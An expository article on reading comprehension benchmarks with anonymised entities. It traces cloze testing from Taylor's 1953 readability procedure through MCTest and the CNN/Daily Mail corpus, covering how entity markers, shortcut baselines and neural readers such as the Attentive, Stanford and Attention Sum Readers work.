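# Reading comprehension benchmarks with anonymised entities, and the cloze design behind them

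## Cloze questions and the problem of answers that need no reading

A reading comprehension benchmark is a fixed collection of texts and questions for measuring how well a computer program answers questions about a text it is given. In benchmarks with anonymised entities, the designers replace every name in the text and the question with a meaningless code, such as ent212, before the program receives them. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), a group at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, built the first large benchmark of this kind from news articles and described it in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. They wanted to rule out answers that a program could produce without the article, either from prior information about the people in the news or from which words usually occur together.

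A cloze question is a sentence with a word or name removed, which the test-taker must restore. A placeholder, usually written X, marks the blank, and the test-taker should work out the answer from the accompanying passage. The format is much older than these benchmarks. It began as a way of grading texts rather than readers, which helps to explain why test-takers can so easily answer from outside knowledge.

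### Taylor's cloze procedure

In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed a new measure of readability, or how easy prose is to read. Researchers at the time relied on formulas, such as Flesch's or Dale and Chall's, that used features of the text like sentence length. As Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) recount in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, a review of the method's uses, Taylor saw that readability also depends on what readers already know and how well the writer's choice of words matches what they expect, neither of which can be captured by counting syllables.

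Taylor's alternative was to have readers fill gaps in a text. The tester takes a passage, typically of about 300 words, and replaces every fifth or seventh word with a blank of fixed length. Readers write in the words they think are missing. An answer counts only if it is the author's exact word, though minor misspellings are allowed, and the readers' combined scores measure how readable the passage is. The name "cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the human tendency to see a broken circle as whole.

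Gibbs (1976), in *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device*, reports that Taylor distinguished cloze from the ordinary sentence-completion exam, in which an examiner removes particular words because each one tests a particular piece of knowledge. Taylor instead counted out the words mechanically, which removes "the" and "of" as readily as nouns and, over enough blanks, gives a fair sample of the text. Taylor compared this to "throwing all potential readability influences in a pot" and sampling the result. One of those influences was the reader's previous knowledge. Including it made sense for Taylor's purpose, because a report on a cricket match is more readable to people who follow cricket.

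Prior knowledge became a problem once testers used the same scores to grade readers. *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (Taylor, 1956) reported that cloze scores also track differences between people in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge, so they do not measure comprehension alone. *"Cloze" readability scores as indices of individual differences in comprehension and aptitude* (Taylor, 1957) compared three ways of choosing the blanks. One version could remove any word, an "easy" version removed only words such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions, and a "hard" version removed only nouns, verbs and adverbs. According to Gibbs, unrestricted deletion did as well as the hard version or better for every purpose except measuring what people had already known about a technical subject, where the hard version did better.

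That exception matters for the machine tests, which remove only names. Researchers have argued since the 1970s over how far even mechanical cloze measures comprehension. A test that always deletes a name is closer to the sentence-completion exam that Taylor contrasted with mechanical cloze, and it probably depends more on prior knowledge.

### The task for a machine

For a program, the exercise has a compact statement. Given a passage d (for "document") and a question q, the program must estimate

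p(a | d, q),

the probability that a is the right answer. A program that takes a passage and a question and returns an answer is a reader. It gives each possible answer a probability and returns the one with the highest, and its accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Taylor's exact scoring carries over well, since a computer can check a name against the right one without having to judge synonyms.

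A small invented example supplies the other terms.

> Passage: Marta Lindqvist sold her bakery in Porvoo to Tom Adeyemi in March. He had worked for her there since 2009. Lindqvist plans to retire to Spain.
>
> Question: X has bought the Porvoo bakery where he used to work.

A named entity is a person, place, organisation or other thing that a text refers to by a proper name. The four in this passage are Marta Lindqvist, Porvoo, Tom Adeyemi and Spain. They make up the candidate set, from which the reader must choose the answer. Some benchmarks list the candidates beside each question. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) point out in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* that the set is implicit in the 2015 news benchmark, because the answer is always an entity in the article.

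Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing. "Marta Lindqvist", "her" and the later "Lindqvist" corefer, and so do "Tom Adeyemi" and "He". A reader that misses the link between "Tom Adeyemi" and "He" cannot tell from the passage that the buyer is the former employee.

The answer is Tom Adeyemi, and a reader should reach it by inferring that if Lindqvist sold the bakery to Adeyemi, then Adeyemi bought it. But the question contains the word "he", and only one man appears in the passage, so a program can find the answer by looking for a masculine first name, without working out who sold what to whom. Such a rule is a shortcut because it finds the right answer without the ability that the test should measure.

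To find out how far shortcuts go, researchers run baselines, which are simple methods that set a minimum score for comparison. Hermann and colleagues used one that always picks the entity mentioned most often in the passage, and another that does the same but skips any entity already named in the question, because a single sentence is unlikely to mention the same thing twice. Both would wrongly pick Lindqvist in the bakery story, but they do better on real news. An article in the CNN part of the benchmark contains about 26 entities on average, so a random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time, yet the most frequent entity is the right answer to 30.5 percent of the questions. A system with 35 percent accuracy would therefore be well above chance but only 4.5 percentage points better than a program that just counts mentions.

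The notation also lets us define "answering without reading" exactly. A program that ignores the passage is estimating p(a | q), the probability of an answer given the question alone. If p(a | q) is enough to identify the right answer, a correct response is no evidence that the program used the passage d.

### Three ways to fill a blank

The answer to a cloze question should come from evidence in the passage. It can also come from world knowledge, which is what a reader or model already knows about the named things, or from word statistics, which are how often words follow or appear with each other.

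People mix all three without noticing. *Cloze Format for Fourth Year Pupils* (Walmsley, 1974) gives a sentence in which Bob found ___ "baseball glove but his ___ was broken". Grammar alone limits the first blank to an article or a word like "his". The second has to be a singular noun, and anyone with some experience of baseball who has just read "glove" will think of "bat". The sentence doesn't mention a bat, so the answer comes from the clue "glove" together with knowledge of the game, and perhaps also from having often heard the two words together.

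World knowledge can also be enough to answer a cloze question. Given "In 1994 X became president of South Africa", most adults will supply Nelson Mandela without reading an article about the election. They can do this because they know about Mandela in particular, so a test-taker who had never heard of him would have to read the article.

People can use word statistics to fill in a blank without knowing the subject. Taylor's example, which Gibbs repeats, was "Please pass the", which people complete with "salt" more often than with "sodium chloride". Both expressions name the same substance, so the preference must come from habits of wording rather than from chemistry.

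Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in headlines from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. One headline, with its last word replaced by X, reads "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". An n-gram language model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences in its training text, would easily fill in "cancer" if it had trained on the Daily Mail, whatever the article said. It would do the same for a headline asking whether saccharin could help beat X, and for another about fish oils and prostate X. Hermann and colleagues attribute this to how often the newspaper writes about curing cancer.

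Most words are harder to predict than that. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* cites older studies in which people read part of a text and then had to guess the next word. Average predictability was generally between 0.2 and 0.3, where 1 would mean that everyone named the right word. But some blanks, like the one after "breast", are much easier than average. These figures also come from people, who have not tallied several years of one newspaper's output as a language model can.

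For a language model, there is no sharp line between world knowledge and word statistics. If it completes the South African sentence correctly, it does so because "Mandela" and "president of South Africa" occurred together in its training text, which could be called either knowledge or co-occurrence. Hermann and colleagues wanted to exclude both, but removing names affects them differently. If a code replaces Mandela's name, the model cannot use what it knows about him, but the ordinary words around the blank remain and still narrow the choice. In the bakery story, codes would hide the fact that Tom is a man's name, but "her" and "He" in the passage would still show which candidate is the man, so the shortcut would still work.

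### Too few questions to learn from

One way to keep world knowledge out is to write about fictional characters. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) did this two years before the news benchmark. The researchers paid crowd workers to write short children's stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. In the example story, James the Turtle pulls the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store and leaves a restaurant without paying for fifteen bags of fries. Because James is invented, the answers have to come from the story. The researchers also limited the vocabulary, apart from capitalised words, to about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know, to make general knowledge less useful.

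They also tried to prevent shortcuts. If a question asks for the name of the dog and only one of the four options occurs in the story, that option must be right, and anyone can find it without understanding the story. In the larger of the set's two parts, they therefore required at least two wrong answers to appear in the story whenever the correct one did. At least two of the four questions on each story had to draw on more than one sentence, which was meant to defeat simple word matching.

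The invented characters in Richardson and colleagues' stories kept programs from relying on world knowledge, but a program that only matched words could still answer many of the questions. Their baseline slides a window along the story and, for each option, finds the stretch that shares the most words with the question and that option combined. It gives rarer words more weight, with a word that occurs C times in the story weighted log(1 + 1/C). It then subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the question's words and the option's words in the story. On the larger part of the test, the baseline got about 58 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing and an average of about 97 percent for the people who checked the questions. It got 55.5 percent on questions that needed several sentences and 60.4 percent on the others. A system built to judge whether one statement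 follows from another did no better.

MCTest's more immediate problem was its size. It has 660 stories and 2,640 questions, with only 370 of the stories set aside for training. It was still an order of magnitude larger than some earlier collections, such as one of 75 stories from a Canadian broadcaster's website for children. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights, which it learns from examples with known answers. A network that starts with no knowledge of English must also learn what words mean from those examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in their review *Machine Reading Comprehension*, judge MCTest high in quality but too small to train neural models. Kočiský and colleagues likewise regard it as a set more for evaluating systems than for training them.

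Richardson and colleagues thought their method could produce at least 5,000 stories with more writers. But each story with its four questions cost about four dollars, so a million questions would have cost about a million dollars at that rate. Other researchers used programs to generate simple stories and questions, which gave them as much data as they wanted. Hermann and colleagues were wary of this approach because systems developed in such closed worlds had tended to fail on the noise and variety of real language.

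"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" took news articles that editors had already summarised and automatically turned the summaries into cloze questions. This produced about a million questions without the expense of hiring people to write them. However, MCTest used fictional stories, which made its questions harder to answer from outside knowledge. News articles lack that protection because they describe real people, and a program may already have a lot of information about them.

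## CNN/Daily Mail (2015): a million questions with the names removed

Hermann and colleagues took their questions from about 93,000 articles on CNN's website and 220,000 on the Daily Mail's. Both sites summarise each article in a few bullet points. The researchers turned these into cloze questions by replacing one entity at a time with a placeholder, so a bullet point that names three entities can yield three questions. The average article yields between four and five questions.

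Hermann and colleagues chose bullet points because these are mostly abstractive, meaning they restate the article in new words. If a question copied a sentence from the article, a program could find the missing name by searching for the same string of words. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) later found that the bullet points reproduce a whole sentence of the article only 1.3 percent of the time. But *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a larger collection of news summaries, found that they have a strong bias towards extraction, or reusing the article's own wording. Hermann and colleagues had noticed the same thing in the Daily Mail. One of its bullet points reads "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article has "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson", so nearly all the words a program needs to match are right beside the answer.

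The published corpus has these dimensions, where a token is a word or a punctuation mark:

| | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest articles | April 2007 | June 2010 |
| Training articles | 90,266 | 196,961 |
| Training questions | 380,298 | 879,450 |
| Validation questions (March 2015) | 3,924 | 64,835 |
| Test questions (April 2015) | 3,198 | 53,183 |
| Average entities per training article | 26.4 | 26.5 |
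| Average tokens per training article | 762 | 813 |

That makes almost 1.4 million questions, though Hermann and colleagues report roughly a million. They left out articles of more than 2,000 tokens, probably because the neural networks of the time were slow and unreliable on long texts. They also left out questions whose answers don't appear in the article. Because every remaining answer is in the article, the dataset doesn't need to list the candidates.

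Splitting the articles by month keeps most reports of the same event together, in either the training data or the test data. But most of the politicians and celebrities in the news in April 2015 had been in the news for years, so a network could have learned about them from the earlier articles and used that world knowledge to answer questions on the later ones. To prevent this, the researchers anonymised the names.

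### Jeremy Clarkson becomes ent212

Hermann and colleagues ran coreference software on each article and its question, then replaced each entity with a code, called an entity marker, that stays the same throughout the passage and the question. According to Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, the software splits the text into tokens, puts it in lower case, finds the named entities and groups the mentions of each one into a chain. Every chain that includes at least one name gets its own marker. They say the marker replaces every mention in the chain, but the items that Hermann and colleagues printed still contain pronouns such as "he" and "his".

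Software has to work out which mentions refer to the same person or thing, a step called coreference resolution, before the names are replaced. A reader can connect "Jeremy Clarkson" in one sentence with "Clarkson" in the next because the surname is the same. If the two mentions became ent212 and ent305, that clue would be gone and there might be nothing else to connect them. Chen and colleagues point out that resolving coreference first helps the reading program a good deal, since other software has already done part of the reading, but hurts it whenever that software makes a mistake. For one article about a British royal couple, the question was "X and ent7 have a son, ent42". The software had given "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers. The network chose the right woman but the wrong marker, so its answer was counted as wrong.

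The example that Hermann and colleagues use to explain the procedure is a report about Jeremy Clarkson, a British television presenter whom the BBC dropped in March 2015 after he attacked a producer. The replacements are:

| Original text | Entity marker |
|---|---|
| Jeremy Clarkson, Clarkson | ent212 |
| BBC | ent381 |
| Top Gear | ent153 |
| British | ent180 |
| Oisin Tymon | ent193 |

The first sentence of the news report says that the BBC producer whom Clarkson allegedly struck will not press charges. The second says that the BBC dropped Clarkson after an investigation found that he had attacked "producer Oisin Tymon". With Clarkson's name replaced by ent212 and Tymon's by ent193, the question is "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and the answer is ent193.

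To find the answer by reading, one has to recognise that the unnamed producer in the first sentence is the one named in the second. The coreference software did not make that link, since it did not replace "the ent381 producer" with a single marker. The item therefore requires a small inference. It also has a shortcut, because the word "producer" comes directly before a marker only once in the two sentences, and that marker is ent193.

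Anyone who followed the affair could have answered the original question without the article. Once markers replace the names, even someone who remembers Tymon's name has to read the passage to answer "ent193".

### Why the markers have to keep changing

Replacing names with codes would achieve little if each entity always had the same code. Suppose ent212 meant Clarkson in every article. A network trained on several years of the Daily Mail would often encounter ent212 near "host", "cars" and ent153, and would soon be able to complete "X returns as host of ent153" without the article. It would have relearned facts about Clarkson with a code in place of his name. The headline about beating breast cancer would be just as easy to complete if "cancer" were always ent9.

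*Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) explains that news is especially open to this because it contains a limited number of names, mostly those of celebrities, so a program can pick up world knowledge from the dataset itself. Hermann and colleagues therefore reassign the markers at random every time a program loads an item. Clarkson may be ent212 on one occasion and ent47 on the next, when ent212 may stand for Tymon or the BBC.

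The effect is easy to state in terms of p(a | q). A fixed code leaves this probability exactly as it was, since every name has simply changed its spelling. Now let the program draw the markers at random from a pool of M, with every assignment equally likely, and let k of them appear in the question. For a reader that sees only the question, each of the other markers is equally likely to be the answer, so

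p(a | q) = 1 / (M − k).

If the reader also knows which n markers occur in the passage, the figure rises to 1 / (n − k), equivalent to a random guess among the remaining entities. Training cannot improve on this, because a question-only reader may be certain that the missing word is "Tymon" without knowing which marker stands for it.

Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, put the pool at roughly 550 markers for CNN. The corpus needs about that many, because the CNN article with the most entities contains 527. A small pool also keeps the network from attaching a meaning to any marker, since each one appears in thousands of articles in thousands of different roles. The network therefore has to treat a marker as a pointer to some entity in the current text.

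Permuting the markers also makes it harder to memorise individual items. Chen and colleagues trained their networks for up to 30 passes through the data. With four or five questions per article, a network could process the same article more than a hundred times. If the markers were fixed, it might memorise ent193 as the answer to a particular question.

Users of the corpus have to handle this step themselves, however. DeepMind's *rc data*, the page where the company released the corpus, provides a script that downloads the articles from an internet archive and writes each question to a file, along with its passage, its answer and a list matching markers to names. The file stores only one assignment, so the program that loads it has to generate any new permutations. The file also contains the real names, which a user could feed to a model by mistake.

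Chen and colleagues replaced the random entity numbers with numbers based on order of first appearance, so that the first entity in the text became entity1, the second entity2 and so on. Training went faster, and accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points on CNN and 0.6 on the Daily Mail. This numbering doesn't identify the entities, but it does indicate how early each one appears, and news articles tend to put the most important things first. A network can learn that pattern from other articles and use it as a weak kind of outside information.

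### The claim to measure comprehension

Hermann and colleagues conclude that performance on the two corpora "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Their argument comes down to three steps:

1. The markers carry no information from outside the passage.
2. So only the passage can supply the answer.
3. So a program that finds the answer has comprehended the passage.

Chen and colleagues find the reasoning behind the markers convincing, but they think the markers make the task somewhat artificial. The last step in that reasoning depends partly on what comprehension means, and whether a reader can comprehend a text without background knowledge. The other two steps are claims about the corpus, which one can test using only its own items.

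A randomly permuted marker has no meaning of its own, but the text around it still contains most of the other details that identify a well-known person. In the Clarkson report, the nationality is gone because the software treated "British" as an entity. The job titles "producer" and "host" remain, and the report still says that ent212 presented one of the most-watched television shows in the world and lost the job after hitting a colleague. Most people who read the news in 2015 could identify ent212 from these details.

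Other items contain even clearer clues. One article, on the 75th birthday of ent164, describes him as an actor and martial-arts star born on 10 March 1940 and repeats the joke that he has counted to infinity twice, so ent164 is clearly Chuck Norris. Another is about the director of a film, based on a best-selling book, in which a billionaire has "certain sexual proclivities", and it opens with a joke about handcuffs. An item that Chen and colleagues reproduce begins with the question of whether the reader has felt "a ripple in the force", which identifies the series as Star Wars. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, print an article from the same corpus that mentions golden lassos, invisible jets and the most popular female superhero, who is clearly Wonder Woman.

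A reader who recognises someone in an article must still match that person to a marker, but can then answer from memory instead of from the text. For example, a reader who recognises the royal couple from "prince ent7" and the date of their son's birth already knows that they have a son, and does not need to find that fact in the article.

In 2015 this weakness was more theoretical than practical. A network trained only on the anonymised corpus could not recognise Chuck Norris from the jokes, because his name never appeared next to them. Chen and colleagues started their network with word vectors computed from other text, but these added outside information only about ordinary words such as "actor", not about the markers. The markers therefore largely shut out world knowledge for the networks of the time. They are much less effective against people, or a language model that has read the same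 news with the names in it.

Permuting the markers guarantees that a program cannot name the right one without the passage. But a program can depend on the passage without reading it in any ordinary sense, since it might only count markers.

Hermann and colleagues published figures on how often the answer is among the most frequent entities in the article:

| The answer is among the | CNN | Daily Mail |
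|---|---|---|
| most frequent entity | 30.5% | 25.6% |
| 2 most frequent | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| 3 most frequent | 58.1% | 53.7% |
| 5 most frequent | 70.6% | 68.1% |
| 10 most frequent | 85.1% | 85.5% |

The five most frequent of 26 entities include the answer about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent if frequency had nothing to do with it. This is because the questions come from bullet points that sum up the article, and a summary usually names the people the article mentions most. Anonymisation doesn't change this. If anything, the markers make counting easier, because the coreference software has already put "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" under one code. In the Chuck Norris article, ent164 occurs six times, and the only other markers stand for the writer and the news network.

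Counting alone still gets most questions wrong, but on seven questions out of ten it effectively narrows the choice to five entities. The words around the blank can then rule out several of those, because "producer X" calls for a person and "in X" for a place.

For some questions, the passage does not determine a single answer. In one, a car bomb has gone off near a police vehicle "in X". The expected answer was the city, but the network predicted the province, which is equally true. In another, militants raid a village "in X", and the network predicted a region when the expected answer was the country. Hermann and colleagues class such questions as ambiguous, "at least following the anonymisation process". With the names in place, a reader might have done better, since headlines for an international audience more often give the country than a little-known region. But the markers were meant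 to exclude such knowledge of how newspapers write.

### What the reviewers asked for

All four anonymous reviewers for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems thought the corpus was valuable, but two raised the points on which the claim about comprehension most needed support.

One reviewer asked how well people would do on the anonymised questions. The same reviewer thought the baselines were weak, because two of the main ones relied on hand-made rules and learned nothing from the training data. The reviewer also suspected that the answers would tend to be frequent entities, and wrote that the task might be less difficult than it seemed if most answers were among the three or five most frequent. Another reviewer wanted an analysis of when and why the method failed, and regretted that there was no test on text with the names left in, but conceded that such a test would take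 a lot more work.

In their reply, Hermann and colleagues agreed that stronger baselines would be good and said they hoped releasing the data would encourage others to build them. They promised to add figures on entity frequency and later added them. On outside knowledge, they described their work as complementary to systems that draw on databases of facts. They did not respond to the question about human performance, and the published paper gives no human score.

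That omission makes every other score harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues observe that anonymisation makes the questions much harder for people and occasionally impossible. A program that answers 65 percent of the questions would have a lot of room to improve if people could answer 95 percent, but little if they could answer only 75 percent.

Hermann and colleagues had the original articles, so they could have made the comparison with named text more easily than the exchange suggests. They ran one of their benchmarks, a system that parses sentences to find out who did what to whom, on the original articles because its parser needed normal text. They argued that the names gave it no significant advantage. The paper reports no results for a neural network on the same text. Such a test would have shown how much the networks lost when markers replaced the names.

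The frequency figures in the reply also differ from those in the paper. According to the reply, the answer lies outside the four most frequent entities more than half the time in both corpora. The published table has no row for the top four, but its row for the top three implies that the answer lies outside the top four in no more than 42 percent of CNN questions and no more than about 46 percent of Daily Mail questions. The reply also puts the answer among the top ten 76 percent of the time, while the table gives 85 percent. Neither document explains the difference. The reviewer had asked for these numbers to judge how hard the task was, and the published ones make it look easier than those in the reply.

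### A second life in summarisation

The bullet points were originally written as summaries, and within a year researchers were using them that way again. Nallapati and colleagues wanted to train networks to write summaries of several sentences, but the existing collections had only one sentence per summary. They made a small change to the released script to restore all the bullet points of each article in their original order. This produced 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) credits Cheng and Lapata with adapting the same corpus for extractive summarisation, in which a program selects sentences from the article instead of writing new ones.

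Nallapati and colleagues released one version with the names and another with numbered markers, and used the markers in their own experiments. They chose the markers to reduce the vocabulary, not because of any concern about world knowledge. A network that writes text picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, and a few hundred markers can replace many thousands of names.

A summary full of markers is not very useful, however, and a different solution to the vocabulary problem soon became popular. See and colleagues built a network that can either produce a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. When summarising a report on the 2015 Nigerian election, a network without this ability put a symbol for "unknown word" where the winner's name should have been, while the copying network wrote "muhammadu buhari". See and colleagues trained their network on the original text, which they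 preferred because it "requires no pre-processing".

The same method can score differently on the two versions of the corpus. Researchers usually grade summaries with ROUGE, a set of measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. A simple baseline uses the first three sentences of the article as the summary. With the names in place, this baseline scored 1.1 points higher on single words and 2.0 points higher on pairs of words than other researchers had reported for the anonymised text. See and colleagues suggest that multi-word names are responsible. Two summaries that both mention "the United Nations" share three words and two pairs, while two that both mention entity5 share one word and no pair within the name.

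For a while this made results hard to compare, as *Newsroom* noted. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) and *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) both dealt with the problem by training and testing on each version separately. By 2019 the version with names had largely replaced the anonymised one. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) briefly notes that its entities are not anonymised, and *Denoising based Sequence-to-Sequence Pre-training for Text Generation* (2019) explains in a footnote that it uses the version with names because it is "considered to be more realistic".

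Public catalogues now present the corpus mainly in this form. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, describes it as a summarisation dataset whose original version was for machine reading. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists it as a "non-anonymized summarization dataset". Later versions in that catalogue also restore the capital letters.

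## How neural readers answer when the names mean nothing

A neural network works on numbers, so a neural reader first looks up each word of the passage and the question in a table that gives its word vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors for "killed" and "deceased" may be similar, for example, which helps the network connect a question that uses one word with a sentence that uses the other.

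An entity marker has a vector too, but the markers are constantly reshuffled, so training can't store facts about a person in it. The vector only has to differ from those of the other markers, so that the network can recognise the marker when it reappears in the same article. Everything else about the entity has to come from the words around the marker.

The neural readers of 2015 gathered that information with a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and computes a vector, the hidden state, from each word and the previous hidden state. The vector therefore keeps some information about earlier words. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much it keeps. A bidirectional LSTM processes the text in both directions and joins the two hidden states at each word. In the Clarkson report, the joined vector at ent193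 would reflect both the word "producer" just before the marker and the "physical and verbal attack" after it.

### The Attentive Reader

The Deep LSTM Reader, the simplest network that Hermann and colleagues built, processed the question and the article as one long sequence and predicted the answer from the final state. An article of up to 2,000 tokens therefore had to fit into a single vector of fixed size, which they saw as a bottleneck. To address this, they used attention, a technique from machine translation and image recognition. It keeps the vectors for all positions in the article and weights each one by its relevance to the question.

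Their Attentive Reader works as follows:

1. A bidirectional LSTM runs over the question. Its final states in the two directions, joined together, form the question vector u.
2. A second bidirectional LSTM runs over the passage and produces a vector y(t) for each position t.
3. The network compares each y(t) with u and computes an attention weight s(t):

   m(t) = tanh(W₁y(t) + W₂u)

   s(t) ∝ exp(w · m(t))

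4. It adds up the passage vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to get one vector for the whole passage:

   r = Σₜ s(t) y(t)

5. It combines r with the question and scores every possible answer a:

   g = tanh(W₃r + W₄u)

   p(a | d, q) ∝ exp(W(a) · g)

W₁ to W₄ are grids of learned weights, w is a learned vector, and W(a) is the vector the network learns for each possible answer a. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. A dot product, such as w · m(t), multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results to give a single score. The sign ∝ means the program then divides by the total so that the weights or probabilities add up to 1.

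The training data gives the right answer to each question but doesn't indicate where in the article the evidence is. The program adjusts all the weights together to make the correct marker more probable. The possible answers in step 5 include every word in the vocabulary, so the network also has to learn that the answer is always a marker.

Hermann and colleagues also tried an Impatient Reader, which repeats steps 3 and 4 after each word of the question and carries the previous r into the next round. They wanted the network to be able to reread the article as it reads the question.

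### The 2015 results

Hermann and colleagues reported these accuracies on the test questions:

| Method | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Most frequent entity not in the question | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Frame-semantic parser | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Word distance | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Deep LSTM Reader (no attention) | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Uniform Reader (equal attention everywhere) | 39.4% | 34.4% |
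| Attentive Reader | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8% | 68.0% |

The parser looks for sentences with the same structure as the question. If the question is "X loves Suse" and the article has "Kim loves Suse", it answers "Kim". When none of its rules applies, it picks the most frequent entity that is not in the question. Picking that entity every time scores 39.3 percent on CNN, so the grammatical analysis added less than one point. According to Hermann and colleagues, the parser missed many relations, partly because of the clipped language of the bullet points.

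The word distance method does much better with less analysis. It lines up the placeholder with each mention of an entity, measures how far each word of the question is from its nearest match in the article, and adds up the distances, capping each at 8. Although it only matches words, its accuracy on CNN is within about 12 points of the Attentive Reader's, which makes it a better baseline for the networks than chance.

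The Uniform Reader is the Attentive Reader with the same weight on every position. On CNN, it scores almost the same as the rule that picks the most frequent entity not in the question. An even average over hundreds of word vectors probably retains little about an entity except how often its marker occurs. Letting the weights vary adds almost 24 points, so most of the Attentive Reader's gain over counting comes from finding the right place in the article. The Impatient Reader, which goes over the article repeatedly, was not clearly better than the Attentive Reader. It scored 0.8 points higher on CNN, or about 26 questions out of 3,198, and 1.0 points lower on the Daily Mail.

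Hermann and colleagues illustrated the Attentive Reader with heat maps, which colour each word of an article by its attention weight. In one article, a serviceman dies in a parachute accident, and a later sentence containing "he was identified" gives his name as ent23. The question is "ent119 identifies deceased sailor as X, who leaves behind a wife". The network answered correctly, which Hermann and colleagues thought required it to connect "killed" with "deceased" and the dead man with "he". They thought it also used rougher cues, such as how close the question's words were to a candidate answer.

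A heat map is weak evidence for either reading. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention on the CNN questions, among other tasks, and it answered 64 percent of them correctly. They then measured how much each prediction depended on each word of the article and compared this with the attention weights. The average agreement for CNN was 0.20, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.48 when they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately. This is probably because an LSTM's vector at ent23 already contains information from other parts of the article, so a high weight there shows which vector the network used, but not which words shaped it. Jain and Wallace add that their own measures of a word's importance are not ground truth either.

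### The Stanford Reader

Chen and colleagues simplified the Attentive Reader and did far better with it. In their version, which later papers call the Stanford Reader, a question vector q and passage vectors pᵢ produce attention weights directly:

αᵢ ∝ exp(qᵀWpᵢ)

o = Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ

The network answers with the entity a in the passage for which e(a) · o is highest, where e(a) is the vector it has learned for that marker as an answer. The expression qᵀWpᵢ is bilinear. A plain dot product would multiply each number in q only by the number in the same position in pᵢ. The grid W lets every number in one vector interact with every number in the other, so the network can learn more flexible correspondences between the wording of a question and an article.

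The Stanford Reader also drops the extra layer that combined r with the question in step 5, and it considers only entities that occur in the passage. It answered 72.7 percent of the CNN questions and 76.0 percent of the Daily Mail questions correctly, almost ten points above the Attentive Reader on CNN and seven on the Daily Mail. It reached 73.6 and 76.6 percent when the markers were renumbered by order of appearance. The size of the improvement over the Attentive Reader surprised Chen and colleagues, who thought only one of their three changes, the bilinear formula, mattered.

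Much simpler methods, including a classifier that Chen and colleagues built from hand-made features, also beat the 2015 networks on CNN. A network by Felix Hill and colleagues uses only five words around each mention of a candidate and five around the placeholder in the question. With some extra guidance in training, it scored 66.8 percent, three points more than the Impatient Reader, which had access to the whole article. Chen and colleagues concluded that a program could do much of the task by matching very local context.

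### Adding up the mentions

Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, left out the blended vector altogether. Their Attention Sum Reader computes a weight for each position with a plain dot product between the question vector g(q) and the passage vector fᵢ(d):

sᵢ ∝ exp(fᵢ(d) · g(q))

It then adds up the weights at all the positions where a candidate occurs:

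p(a | d, q) ∝ Σ sᵢ, over the positions i where a occurs.

They worried that blending could produce an answer that nothing in the passage supports. Their example is a report that people saw a UFO in January and again in March, with the question "An observer has spotted a UFO in X". A network might weight the two months equally and average their vectors, and the word closest to the average may well be "February", as it is with one widely used set of word vectors. Adding up the weights avoids this because "February" doesn't occur in the passage and so gets no weight.

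The drawback is that every mention adds to an entity's total. A longer version of the bakery story could contain Lindqvist's marker three times and Adeyemi's once. Asked who bought the bakery, the network might give Adeyemi's mention a weight of 0.40, because that sentence fits the question best, and each of Lindqvist's mentions 0.15, for a total of 0.45. The remaining 0.15 would go to other entities.

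| Candidate | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Adeyemi | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The reader answers "Lindqvist", who sold the bakery. Three poor matches have outweighed one good one.

Kadlec and colleagues acknowledge that the sum inherently favours frequent words, and they found that accuracy drops significantly when the right answer is rarer than other candidates. In one error they print, the right answer occurs three times in the article, once with the word "film". The reader chose an entity that occurs seven times, six of them with "film". They think "film" probably misled the reader.

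The bias toward frequent entities often helps on this corpus, because the answers tend to be frequent, but a model can score well without it. A network by Sosuke Kobayashi and colleagues combines an entity's mentions by taking the largest value at each position in their vectors, which doesn't reward repetition in the same way. It scored 70.7 percent on CNN, compared with 69.5 percent for the Attention Sum Reader.

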